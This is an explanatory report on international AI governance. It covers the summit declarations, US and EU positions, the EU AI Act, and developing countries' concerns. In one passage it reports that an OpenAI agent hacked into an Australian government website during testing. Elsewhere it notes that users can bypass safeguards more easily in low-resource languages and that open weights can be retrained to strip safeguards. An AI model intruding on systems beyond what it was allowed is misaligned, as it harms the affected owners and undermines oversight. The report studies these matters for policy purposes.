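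The selection argument has limits. Downs and colleagues admit that their estimates of depth are crude. They also have to explain away some deep agreements without strong enforcement, such as the START treaty, which cut the nuclear warheads it counted by about 40 percent. They reply that the Soviet Union was falling apart at the time, so its earlier behaviour is a bad guide to what it would have done without the treaty. This reply is reasonable, but it makes their theory harder to refute.

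They do not object to shallow agreements as such. Their argument, like Abbott and Snidal's case for hard law, applies only where states are tempted to cheat, so it does not count against soft agreements on testing. But even if governments kept all of those agreements, we would learn almost nothing about whether they would keep one to hold back the most capable models.

### Why states break promises

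Downs and colleagues criticised Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, among others. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) starts from the assumption that states mostly intend to keep their agreements. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that nobody can prove this with statistics, but they find it more useful than the opposite assumption because it directs attention to problems that can be fixed.

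In their account, deliberate cheating is rare, and most apparent violations have one of three causes:

- The text is ambiguous, so governments can honestly disagree about what it requires.
- The government lacks the money, staff or expertise to do what it promised.
- The change takes time, so a government that looks like a violator this year may only be late.

Penalties do little when a country is unable to comply. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of ozone-damaging chemicals, as the treaty required. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without help. Punishing them would not have produced the data, so technical assistance was the better response.

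For cases that assistance cannot solve, Chayes and Chayes rely on regular review. A government whose conduct looks suspicious has to explain itself to the others, who examine each of its excuses. If the excuses fail, it has to either comply or openly break its word, which even a powerful state finds uncomfortable. The Soviet Union maintained for years that a large radar at Krasnoyarsk was for tracking objects in space, but it eventually admitted that the radar violated the treaty on missile defences and agreed to remove it. Persuasion was not the only pressure, because the United States had also made future arms control progress conditional on resolving the issue.

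This is a good argument that an agreement can be useful without penalties. It also suggests that a useful AI declaration would contain a fairly clear task, a duty to report on it, help for governments that cannot manage it alone, and a regular meeting to review the reports. The summits provide the meeting, but the New Delhi Declaration lacks the rest, so other governments would have nothing to review. The Seoul commitments are more precise and fit this model better.

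Chayes and Chayes also make a point more favorable to the summits, which is that the care states put into negotiating a text is evidence that they expect it to constrain them. If summit declarations had no effect, the United States would have had no reason to refuse the Paris statement, and negotiators in New Delhi would not have needed to write "voluntary" ten times. Governments evidently thought that other states or their own citizens might later use looser wording against them. This suggests that such declarations have some effect, though it also shows that governments carefully avoid that effect when they can.

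### Whether a declaration takes the place of action

Some critics think weak declarations do harm. A minister whose voters are worried about AI can endorse a text at a summit and announce it at home. The public then assumes that governments are dealing with the problem, and pressure for a law fades. Coverage by India's state broadcaster could have this effect. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the text "a significant milestone in global cooperation" and reported that countries had expressed their commitment. That summary was generous, because the declaration uses the phrase "take note" six times.

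Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety and has called for binding rules, disagrees that such texts are useless. He told AFP that the New Delhi commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that the most important thing was to have any commitments at all. He wants countries to build on them until they have legal force. After the Paris summit, Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, which brings companies and civil society together, told Axios that important discussions about safety were taking place there even if the official results showed little progress.

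Evidence that declarations replace laws is thin. Showing that they do would require a case in which a government dropped or weakened a planned law because it had endorsed a summit text. The EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and still adopted its binding AI Act the following year. The Trump administration opposed global rules both before and after New Delhi, so its endorsement did not replace rules it would otherwise have supported. It is more plausible that declarations take time away from other negotiations, because diplomats who spend weeks finding wording that 90 countries can accept have less time to work on a narrower agreement with more substance.

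The Future of Life Institute also feared that an empty text is worse than none, so it wanted countries to reject the Paris statement. Britain and the United States did, but Britain complained of a lack of substance, while the United States warned that regulation could hold back innovation. The next host could not win both back by making the text stronger on regulation. India got both to sign a text that addressed risk even less, so this refusal, at least, did not lead to anything more ambitious.

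### New host, new agenda

*AI regulation takes backseat Paris summit* reports that governments and companies had agreed at Seoul to define risk thresholds at the Paris summit, meaning levels of danger at which a model would require protective measures internationally. These would have been a first step from common testing towards enforceable limits. France focused the summit on other topics, and it did not produce the thresholds. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* says that Paris was supposed to build on the promises from Bletchley and Seoul but "ignored them entirely".

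No official had the job of preventing this. The series has no secretariat, a permanent staff that would keep records, prepare meetings and remind governments of unfinished business. The troika of hosts can pass on advice, but it cannot oblige a host to take up its predecessor's unfinished tasks. *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026) describes each summit as a "complex tussle" between the ambitions of the host country and those of the AI industry, in which the original focus on safety has become diluted.

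Many people welcomed the new agendas, however. *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, by the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, criticised the summit's result but welcomed the shift away from the earlier focus on safety. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) judged India's agenda "more public-interest facing" than its predecessors and described the Bletchley signatories as dominated by the global North. Britain was free to choose the subject in 2023, and it is hard to see why that choice should have bound India in 2026.

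This is a better reason to add subjects than to drop tasks. France could have held its sessions on medicine and energy and still asked a small group to report on thresholds. The scientific report and the institute network continued when the host changed because each has its own staff and timetable, which suggests that unfinished work needs to be given to a body outside the host's government.

Chayes and Chayes describe what a permanent organisation can do with such work. From 1954, governments tried to stop oil tankers from polluting the sea by limiting how much oil a ship could discharge on a voyage. The UN's shipping organisation tightened the limits over time, but the results were modest because nobody could easily check what a captain did far from land. In 1978 it switched to requiring new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, which port officials could see, and compliance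 came close to 100 percent.

The new rule also needed political support, which grew as environmental groups gained influence and the big oil companies changed sides. But the organisation had survived 24 years of disappointing results and had a record of what had failed. An AI summit secretariat could keep a similar record if governments made it promises specific enough to check. It could have pressed France about the thresholds from Seoul, but the New Delhi text would give it very little to follow up in Geneva.

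## What the United States and the European Union want from international agreements

The United States and the EU both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, but they disagree about the purpose of such texts. SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios rejected global governance in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, before India had released the declaration. The EU announced the same day that it would endorse the text. In the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026), officials gave "strengthening global AI governance" as one of their aims.

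### How the American position changed

Under President Biden, the United States treated AI safety as a problem for many governments to address together. It endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024 and hosted the founding meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes that November. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, argued in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024) that the country had to compete but also needed partners for "great challenges that no one country can solve on its own".

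This cooperation had limits. In its last days, the Biden administration issued an export rule that sorted countries into tiers with different access to advanced American chips, and it placed India in the second tier. The Trump administration repealed the rule, and Kratsios reminded his hosts of the repeal in New Delhi.

Vice President JD Vance announced the new position at the Paris summit in February 2025. He told the audience he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He also warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and criticised the EU's digital rules. That September, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, according to *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic account from the Lexington Institute.

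The administration offered an alternative in June 2026 at a Washington meeting of Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Thirty-five governments signed a statement there on "AI opportunity". At the meeting, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau called for an end to "the myth of AI global governance" in the UN and in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China promotes (Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

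Trump also rejected international regulation before the UN General Assembly on 22 September, and announced that his government would now use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Digital Journal, *Trump rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026). The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were on their way to the UN to ask for international oversight (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). Kratsios then told the Security Council that the United States opposed any "globalist" system for controlling superintelligence and saw no reason to pause its development, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*.

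### The case for national rules and trade

Kratsios (2026) gave the fullest version of the American argument in his New Delhi speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He started from the idea that AI governance has to serve "the particular needs and interests of particular people" and must therefore be local. He told the Security Council in September that Americans' elected representatives would make the rules for Americans, and that other countries should do the same for their own people. Voters can remove a legislature that passes a bad AI law, but they have no comparable way to remove the staff of an international agency.

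The administration also distrusts the other countries that would belong to such an agency. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The United States is home to most frontier developers, so it would bear much of the burden of any global limit. Yet it would have no more say than a country with no AI industry if each state had one vote.

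Kratsios argues that rules aimed at "speculative risks" slow growth and protect large companies. A large company can hire a department to deal with regulators, but a start-up may not be able to. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he thinks fear held back for decades. He prefers rules for particular uses of AI. A medical regulator, for instance, would update its existing rules to cover medical AI. He also thinks central control is itself dangerous, because a government could use it for tyranny.

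Instead of a global regime, Kratsios proposed that countries buy American chips, data centres and models, run them on their own territory and adapt them to local languages. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, calls this "innovation sovereignty" and contrasts it with "digital sovereignty", the attempt to build every layer of the technology at home. According to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026), Helberg also argued that a purpose-built group was needed because existing forums such as the G7 and G20 might not suit the AI economy. Supporters of the summit series make a similar argument for a separate forum on frontier AI safety.

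The argument from elections is strong when the people who make a rule also live with the result, but weaker when the harm crosses a border. If criminals use a Californian model to attack a hospital in Nairobi, Kenyan voters cannot remove anyone who had authority over the developer. An international agreement also does not have to bypass elected governments. The Senate has approved many arms control treaties, which American agencies then carried out under American law. Kratsios's objection is therefore stronger against a world regulator than against a treaty that each country ratifies and enforces itself.

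The UN does not claim to be building a world regulator either. Its technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, replied to Kratsios in September 2025 that regulation "stays where regulation can be done in sovereign jurisdictions" and that the UN was only providing places to cooperate, according to *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. Kratsios answered a year later that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance. This objection is more serious, because campaigners such as Stuart Russell do hope that non-binding texts will become binding.

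The nuclear comparison supports Kratsios's argument less than he suggests. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl caused much of the public fear of nuclear power, so better safety might have helped the industry more than lighter rules. Kratsios also named a lack of public trust as one of two main obstacles to AI adoption in the United States, and accepted that earning that trust requires policies to protect the public.

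The administration has also been willing to restrict AI itself. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its newest models, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Anthropic said the department was worried that the models could fall into the wrong hands. Asked about AI's dangers that month, Helberg described a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing the most advanced models, meant to protect partner countries from attack. The administration evidently accepts that some models are dangerous enough for a government to intervene. It wants to decide alone when to do so, although the order affected users in other countries who had no say in it.

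### Which texts the United States will sign

The New Delhi Declaration made no demands of the United States and suited American policy. MeriTalk highlighted the declaration's support for policies that "enable innovation", a phrase close to the administration's own language. Much of the rest concerns access and adoption, and Kratsios had come to New Delhi to sell American technology for those purposes.

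The United States probably also accepted India's text because of its relations with the host. India signed the Pax Silica Declaration alongside American officials in New Delhi at about the time of the summit (New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*). Refusing India's text, as Vance's delegation had refused the French one, would have been awkward and would have gained the United States nothing.

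The statement that the United States promoted in June is hardly firmer than the summit texts. Its official title is the "Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership", though American officials presented it as a declaration. In the version published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories "aim to", "plan to", "seek to", "endeavor to" and "intend to" take steps such as supporting "pro-innovation regulation", developing supply chains and helping private investment across borders. The word "trusted" appears six times, while "safety" and "risk" do not appear. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) described the signatories as committing to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, which is a little stronger than the statement's wording. A government could sign the statement and still pass a strict AI law, as long as it believed the law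 would promote investment in the long run.

Pax Silica has therefore attracted some of the same criticism as the summits. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean considers it the best available group for its purpose, but notes complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. He found few tangible results, among them a training initiative with Stanford University and a pilot project to speed up shipments through Panama, and no clear partnerships between governments and companies.

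American officials seem to have noticed the weakness. In August, Reuters obtained a draft letter warning the 35 signatories of the June statement that they could not also belong to China's rival framework. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the letter as describing membership as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". Kazakhstan, which has minerals that chipmakers need, had joined both groups. The letter was still a draft, but it was an attempt to turn a non-binding text into a firm promise, which is what the administration fears the UN will do.

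In November the United States signed another declaration, in San Francisco, on preventing the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists nine other signatories: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The EU is not among them.

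These choices suggest that the United States objects to particular kinds of coordination more than to coordination itself. It works with selected partners on supply chains, export controls and the protection of technology, which can require changes in national policy. It also endorsed the New Delhi text alongside China, so China's presence does not rule out American support. The administration has refused any text that appears to favour regulation or to give an international body a role in it. A summit host can probably get American support for shared evidence about cyberattacks, but not for a shared limit on models.

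### The companies' accord and the new Congress

In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) described the White House and its allies as "lonely" in wanting AI development to accelerate without ground rules from governments. By her account, even China's leader, Xi Jinping, differs from Trump, who wants to leave AI "exactly where it is." The 35 signatures in June show that Washington has plenty of partners for trade and investment in AI, but many of them also support rules.

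Domestic pressure for rules was also growing. At the end of September, after a meeting at the White House, leading AI and technology companies signed an accord to "self-police" their development of AI. Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026) linked the accord to public alarm about AI systems escaping their confines. The week before, OpenAI had revealed that one of its agents had hacked into an Australian government website during testing.

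The accord fits the administration's approach, since it leaves restraint to the companies and creates no international body. A "morally binding" promise carries no legal penalty, so it depends on someone noticing and objecting when a company breaks it. Companies made the Seoul commitments at an international summit, where any of the governments present could later ask about them. Foreign governments have less standing to ask about an accord that followed a meeting at the White House. Australia, whose website OpenAI's agent had entered, has as much interest as the United States in whether the companies keep their promises.

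Congress could change more than the companies can, though mostly in domestic policy. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January 2027, but they cannot make President Trump join a negotiation or endorse a declaration. He would have to agree to negotiate a treaty, and two thirds of the senators present would then have to approve it. He can also veto ordinary laws, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. The United States is therefore unlikely to formally return to global AI governance before his term ends in January 2029.

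A new law on frontier AI could still matter abroad. If Congress required developers to test their most capable models and report the results, the EU could align its own requirements with the American ones. Kratsios could hardly object in principle, because elected representatives would have made the rule. Congress also controls the American AI safety institute's budget and could require the institute to publish its research and share results with the other institutes in the network. Congress could put such provisions in a large spending bill, which a president is less likely to veto over one small agency.

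### What EU law requires of general-purpose models

The EU already has the kind of law that American critics warn against. The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sorts most uses of AI by risk and has separate rules for general-purpose models. A company that offers such a model in the EU must follow these rules even if it is based elsewhere.

A provider's basic duties are to keep technical documentation, explain the model to companies that build products with it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

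Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, then assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Because the threshold may become outdated, the Commission may change it and designate individual models below it.

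The Commission's AI Office supervises these providers. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model for evaluation and, in serious cases, order the provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. Inside the EU, these powers come close to an enforceable limit. But the act does not prohibit any specific model capability, so the AI Office and the provider have to argue about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

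The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns the general duties into steps. Its chapter on safety and security covers four risks in particular: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A company that signs this chapter must decide in advance what level of each risk it would accept, assess its model against those levels and send the AI Office a report around the time of release. After a serious incident, the company has between two and fifteen days to make a first report, depending on the harm.

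Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that declines must still show in some other way that it complies with the act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral signed it in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The rules take effect in stages:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
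| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, including by fines |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, under the Commission's proposed delay (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, under the same proposal (originally August 2027) |

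The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies need for compliance were not ready. European companies had also lobbied for more time and the American government had criticised the act, but how much each influenced the decision is unclear. The proposal did not move the dates for general-purpose models, so the EU has been most flexible about everyday uses of AI and has kept to its schedule for the models that the summits were originally about.

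### Why a bloc with binding law signs soft texts

The EU's AI Act can keep a dangerous model off the European market, but it cannot stop someone outside Europe from using that model to attack a European power grid. It also does not apply to a model that a developer keeps for its own use in another country and never offers in the EU. The EU depends on other governments in these cases, and most of them are not ready to accept a binding agreement.

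The EU's requests to those governments are modest. Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, spoke for the EU and its member states at the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026. In his speech, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) as *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), he asked for an independent scientific baseline, the involvement of companies and researchers, and timely sharing of information about frontier AI. He warned of a "race to the bottom" in which countries pursue technical progress at any cost, but he did not ask for a treaty or an international regulator. In his view, the meeting would succeed if it brought clarity and participants showed they were willing to continue.

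Viola gave a good reason to begin with evidence. He said governments were basing important decisions on "projections, on advocacy, on competitive pressure", and needed findings that experts from many countries had checked. Such findings also serve the EU's interests. If the AI Office restricts an American model based on its own tests, Washington may suspect protectionism. A test that several countries had developed together would be harder to dismiss.

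The EU can also endorse non-binding summit declarations without changing its laws, because the AI Act already requires far more than any of them. The New Delhi Declaration is therefore as shallow for the EU as it is for the United States, in Downs and colleagues' sense that it requires little that either would not have done anyway. The EU may hope that others will gradually adopt its ideas, but such declarations are a weak way to spread them.

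Like the United States, the EU goes to summits partly to promote its own industry. While in New Delhi for the summit, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen launched an office to connect European companies with Indian technology workers and a competition to develop large European AI models. Her statement on the day of the endorsement was about talent and European capabilities.

Some EU members have since supported a declaration closer to the EU's concerns. The November *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models by itself. Sullivan made almost the same point about great challenges in 2024, but the United States did not sign the declaration.

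### The dispute over European digital rules

Most of the companies that offer models with systemic risk in Europe are American, so the United States sees the AI Act as foreign regulation of its leading industry. Helberg has promised to resist the "extraterritorial reach of censorship and burdensome regulations". In Brussels in April 2026, he warned that European rules were driving American companies away and that Europe was falling behind by a margin that "will not be reversible in years", Nextgov reported.

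The American complaint has some merit. A developer may use its European safety process worldwide because running a separate one for other markets would be too expensive. Americans are then subject to a rule that none of their elected representatives voted for. The EU also has few frontier developers, so it would lose less if its rules slowed development.

The European answer is that every country sets conditions for products sold on its territory. A European drug company needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration before it can sell a medicine in the United States, and few people call this global governance. Mistral has the same duties as its American competitors, and any company may keep a model out of Europe if it finds the conditions too burdensome. The European argument is better on the principle, but the Commission's own proposal to delay part of the act suggests that critics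 had reason to call some of the conditions too heavy.

Much of the anger concerns other laws. The Digital Markets Act restricts the largest technology companies, and the Digital Services Act regulates how online platforms deal with illegal content. In December 2025 the Commission fined Musk's platform X 120 million euros under the Digital Services Act. Later that month, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law, and four campaigners from entering the United States. The charge of "censorship" comes from this dispute and has little to do with whether developers should test models for the ability to help make biological weapons. But officials who argue about all the laws at once will find it harder to agree on testing.

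The quarrel has not prevented large deals. The EU plans to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips under its trade agreement with the United States, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. The two sides also linked chip sales to security in their joint statement of August 2025, which said the EU would work to align its requirements for protecting technology with American ones. EU member governments gave the trade deal final approval in June 2026, according to SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026). If the EU keeps its promise on security, that will be a clearer case of mutual adjustment than anything in the summit declarations.

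### Where the two sides still cooperate

The EU joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presented this as a way to strengthen chip supplies and contribute to Europe's "tech sovereignty", although Helberg had been arguing against digital sovereignty that same week. The announcement covered the group's founding declaration on supply chains but did not mention the separate statement on AI opportunity.

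Joining Pax Silica was controversial in Europe. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* notes that France had called the pact "colonisation" and that Brussels had presented plans to reduce its dependence on foreign technology only two weeks earlier. Several member states had already moved ahead on their own, which put pressure on the rest to join as a bloc. The member states attached conditions. According to Agence Europe's *EU member states set to authorise Commission*, membership would not affect the EU's own export controls or its screening of foreign investment, and the Commission joined on the understanding that Europe's access to advanced chips was guaranteed. The EU has something to offer in return, because chipmakers everywhere depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML.

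Cooperation on testing is older but more limited. From 2021 the two sides met in a Trade and Technology Council, where officials drew up a shared list of AI terms and a plan for common measures of whether AI systems are trustworthy. In April 2024 they announced a dialogue between the AI Office and the American AI safety institute. Both bodies still belong to the institute network, though the American one has become a weak partner.

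American companies that signed the Code of Practice have to describe their risk assessments to the AI Office. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily let the American government review models for cybersecurity and national security risks before release. Companies can use much of the same work for both, so a European regulator and an American reviewer may receive evidence about the same hacking abilities from the same company, even if their governments never agree on a common rule.

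Cyberattacks are the most promising subject for more direct cooperation. Viola told the UN dialogue that attackers could use AI to search power grids for weaknesses. Helberg saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on cybersecurity, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. He was speaking of partners in general rather than the EU, and added that the administration had not yet decided how to proceed.

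## What developing countries want from AI negotiations

Even if the United States and the EU began sharing warnings about AI-assisted cyberattacks, many poorer countries could do little with them. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, compared with six in low-income countries, according to World Bank figures that Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, cited before the Bridgetown summit (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). A health ministry without such a team might learn of a flaw in its hospital software and have nobody to fix it. Many developing countries therefore come to AI negotiations asking for skills, equipment and a say in the rules, as well as, or sometimes instead of, limits on frontier models.

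### The gap in compute, use and languages

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) estimates in its preliminary report that in 2025 the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 percent and all other countries had 10 percent. By the report's count, American institutions produced 59 notable new models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. China calls itself a developing country, but it is also a supplier of AI. Other developing countries have a very small share of computing power and new models, since the figures for the rest of the world also include Britain, France, Canada and South Korea.

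Private investment in AI is just as concentrated. Stanford University's AI Index put it at about $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China in 2024.

AI use has spread further than AI development. The panel estimates that over a billion people use conversational AI every week, though far fewer in the global South than in the North. According to Microsoft, about a quarter of working-age people in the North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with about one in seven in the South. Part of the reason is that only about a quarter of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with more than nine in ten in high-income countries. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also lists unreliable electricity, poor data, and a lack of skills and good management as causes.

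Language is another barrier. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers build and test AI models in only a small fraction of them. The panel cites an estimate that over 1,000 languages already have enough data and digital infrastructure for developers to include them properly. In September 2026, 60 organisations, including frontier developers and governments, set a five-year goal of helping more than 3 billion people use AI in their own language (Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026)). The target roughly indicates how many people current models serve badly.

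The panel warns that countries relying on foreign models, cloud services and data may gain access to AI but lose practical control over its standards and safeguards. In June 2026, an American order cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's newest models, which led people in India to call for faster work on domestic AI. Washington later lifted the restriction.

### The argument that development comes first

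Going without AI does immediate harm in countries with few doctors and teachers. The panel cites India, where AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The screening has saved the sight of thousands. A health minister who postponed such a programme until governments agreed on AI safety standards could estimate how many people would go blind in the meantime. The minister could not estimate how many people a catastrophe caused by a frontier model would harm, and could do little to prevent one because the developers are in other countries.

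The World Bank made the broader economic case in August. Its *World Development Report 2026* (2026) observes that development is progressing at its slowest pace in 75 years and describes AI as a rare chance to speed it up. The report recommends "small AI", meaning cheap tools that work over text messages, voice calls or basic phones. Indermit Gill, the bank's chief economist, called AI "a lifeline" for developing economies (Asharq Al-Awsat, *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance*, 2026). The bank also warned that the window for seizing this chance is narrow (Fitzgerald, *World Bank warns developing countries have narrow window to embrace AI*, 2026). T20 South Africa's *Unlocking AI Capacity in Low-and Middle-Income Countries (LMICs)*, a policy brief for South Africa's G20 presidency, likewise suggests that the AI divide could prove more disruptive than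 the older divide in internet access.

The common fear that AI will automate jobs also applies less to poorer countries. The share of jobs that generative AI could automate in low- and middle-income countries is less than a third of the share in rich ones, according to *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality* (Roy, 2026).

Many governments also suspect that rich countries will write rules that keep latecomers out. If an agreement required an outside audit costing several million dollars before anyone released a highly capable model, OpenAI could easily afford it, but a start-up in São Paulo might give up. A freeze on training more capable models would be worse for latecomers, because it would preserve the lead of American and Chinese companies.

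India has particular reasons to be suspicious. It never signed the nuclear non-proliferation treaty of 1968, which it considers discriminatory because the treaty allows five states to keep their nuclear weapons. The Biden administration also put India in the second tier for access to advanced chips. Many other countries have had no part in writing AI rules. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none (United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*). That count is now dated because 90 countries have endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, though a country can endorse a text without having helped to draft it.

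The suspicion is reasonable, but most developing countries do not plan to build the models that a frontier agreement would cover, and the World Bank tells them they don't need to. Rules for the most capable models would not affect AI tools for eye screening and crop forecasting.

The exception is models with published weights. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that a country using such a model can keep sensitive data at home, and that the developer cannot revoke access. But anyone can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot see or stop the misuse. An agreement that restricted publication of the most capable weights would therefore reduce a serious risk but also remove one of poorer countries' best protections against dependence. This is probably the hardest conflict between the two aims.

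The development argument also overstates how certain the benefits are. The eye screening in India worked because an existing care network could treat the patients identified. The same software would do much less good in a district without an eye clinic. The panel found that most research on AI's economic effects covers rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, so estimates of the gains for a small farm or a market stall are largely guesswork. When the United Nations released the panel's report, Amandeep Gill said that "the benefits land where institutions, skills and data already exist."

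### The reply that safety and inclusion are inseparable

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued at the Bridgetown summit that development and safety are inseparable, because a state that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its own people (Tan (2026), in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*). She accepts that exclusion is harmful, but she thinks a country also needs the means to check the systems it adopts.

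The best evidence for her view concerns language. According to the scientific panel, models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. Safeguards can also miss local forms of abuse. For example, the panel says that a filter designed around English-language bank fraud might not recognise an East African scam that uses mobile money and a local language. The joint tests led by Singapore had also found that safeguards were often weaker in languages other than English. A ministry that relies on a developer's English test results therefore does not know how safe the model will be for its own citizens.

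The panel returned to this problem in a brief on capacity building, published the day before the Bridgetown summit. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network, gives its main findings:

- Countries can build AI capacity in several ways, and developing frontier models is only one of them.
- Applications for specific tasks in health and agriculture have already brought documented benefits.
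- Users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little data.
- Figures for compute, models and people trained give an incomplete picture, because a country also needs expertise, relevant data, effective institutions and the ability to evaluate AI.

The brief recommends developing evaluation sets with native speakers. In Kenya, for instance, a testing team could ask Swahili speakers to write several hundred requests that a safe model should refuse, including some about local scams, and a similar number of ordinary requests that it should answer. The team would run both sets through the model, have native speakers grade the replies and compare the results with those from equivalent English sets. If the model refused 95 percent of the dangerous requests in English but only 70 percent in Swahili, the government would have a specific fault to show the developer.

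This kind of test requires specialists, native speakers and access to the model, but no supercomputer. It is one of the cheaper forms of capacity building and would be useful to any government that buys AI for schools or clinics. Barbados has done something comparable for its banks, but asked a broader question. Its financial regulators found no measurable evidence that AI currently threatens financial stability, but urged closer monitoring of how firms use it (Joseph (2026), in *AI no immediate threat to financial system, CBB report finds*).

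A small country that finds a fault in an AI model can warn the public or refuse to buy the model, but the developer may decide that the market is too small to justify fixing the fault. Local testing also cannot stop a criminal abroad from using a model against a hospital in Nairobi. Mottley's argument therefore supports testing and incident response in every country more strongly than it supports limits on frontier models, which depend on the countries where the developers are based.

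### Five countries with different interests

Developing countries sometimes vote together at the UN. In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the scientific panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with two abstentions (South Centre (2026)). Paraguay, a developing country, joined the United States in voting against. Developing countries differ more in what they do at home and which agreements they join. Barbados is a special case because the World Bank classes it as high-income, while the UN counts it among the small island developing states.

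| Country | Texts endorsed at the summits | Domestic rules and plans | Emphasis abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | All four summits | Guidelines of November 2025; no general AI law | Access, investment and leadership of the global South |
| Brazil | Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi | A general AI bill, which the Senate passed in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies | A central role for the UN |
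| Kenya | All four summits | Data protection law of 2019; national AI strategy for 2025–2030 | Skills and joint testing |
| South Africa | Paris | Data protection law with limits on automated decisions; draft policy framework of 2024 | African priorities in the G20 |
| Barbados | None at Bletchley, Seoul or Paris | Data protection law of 2019 | Buyers' rights, liability and capacity building |

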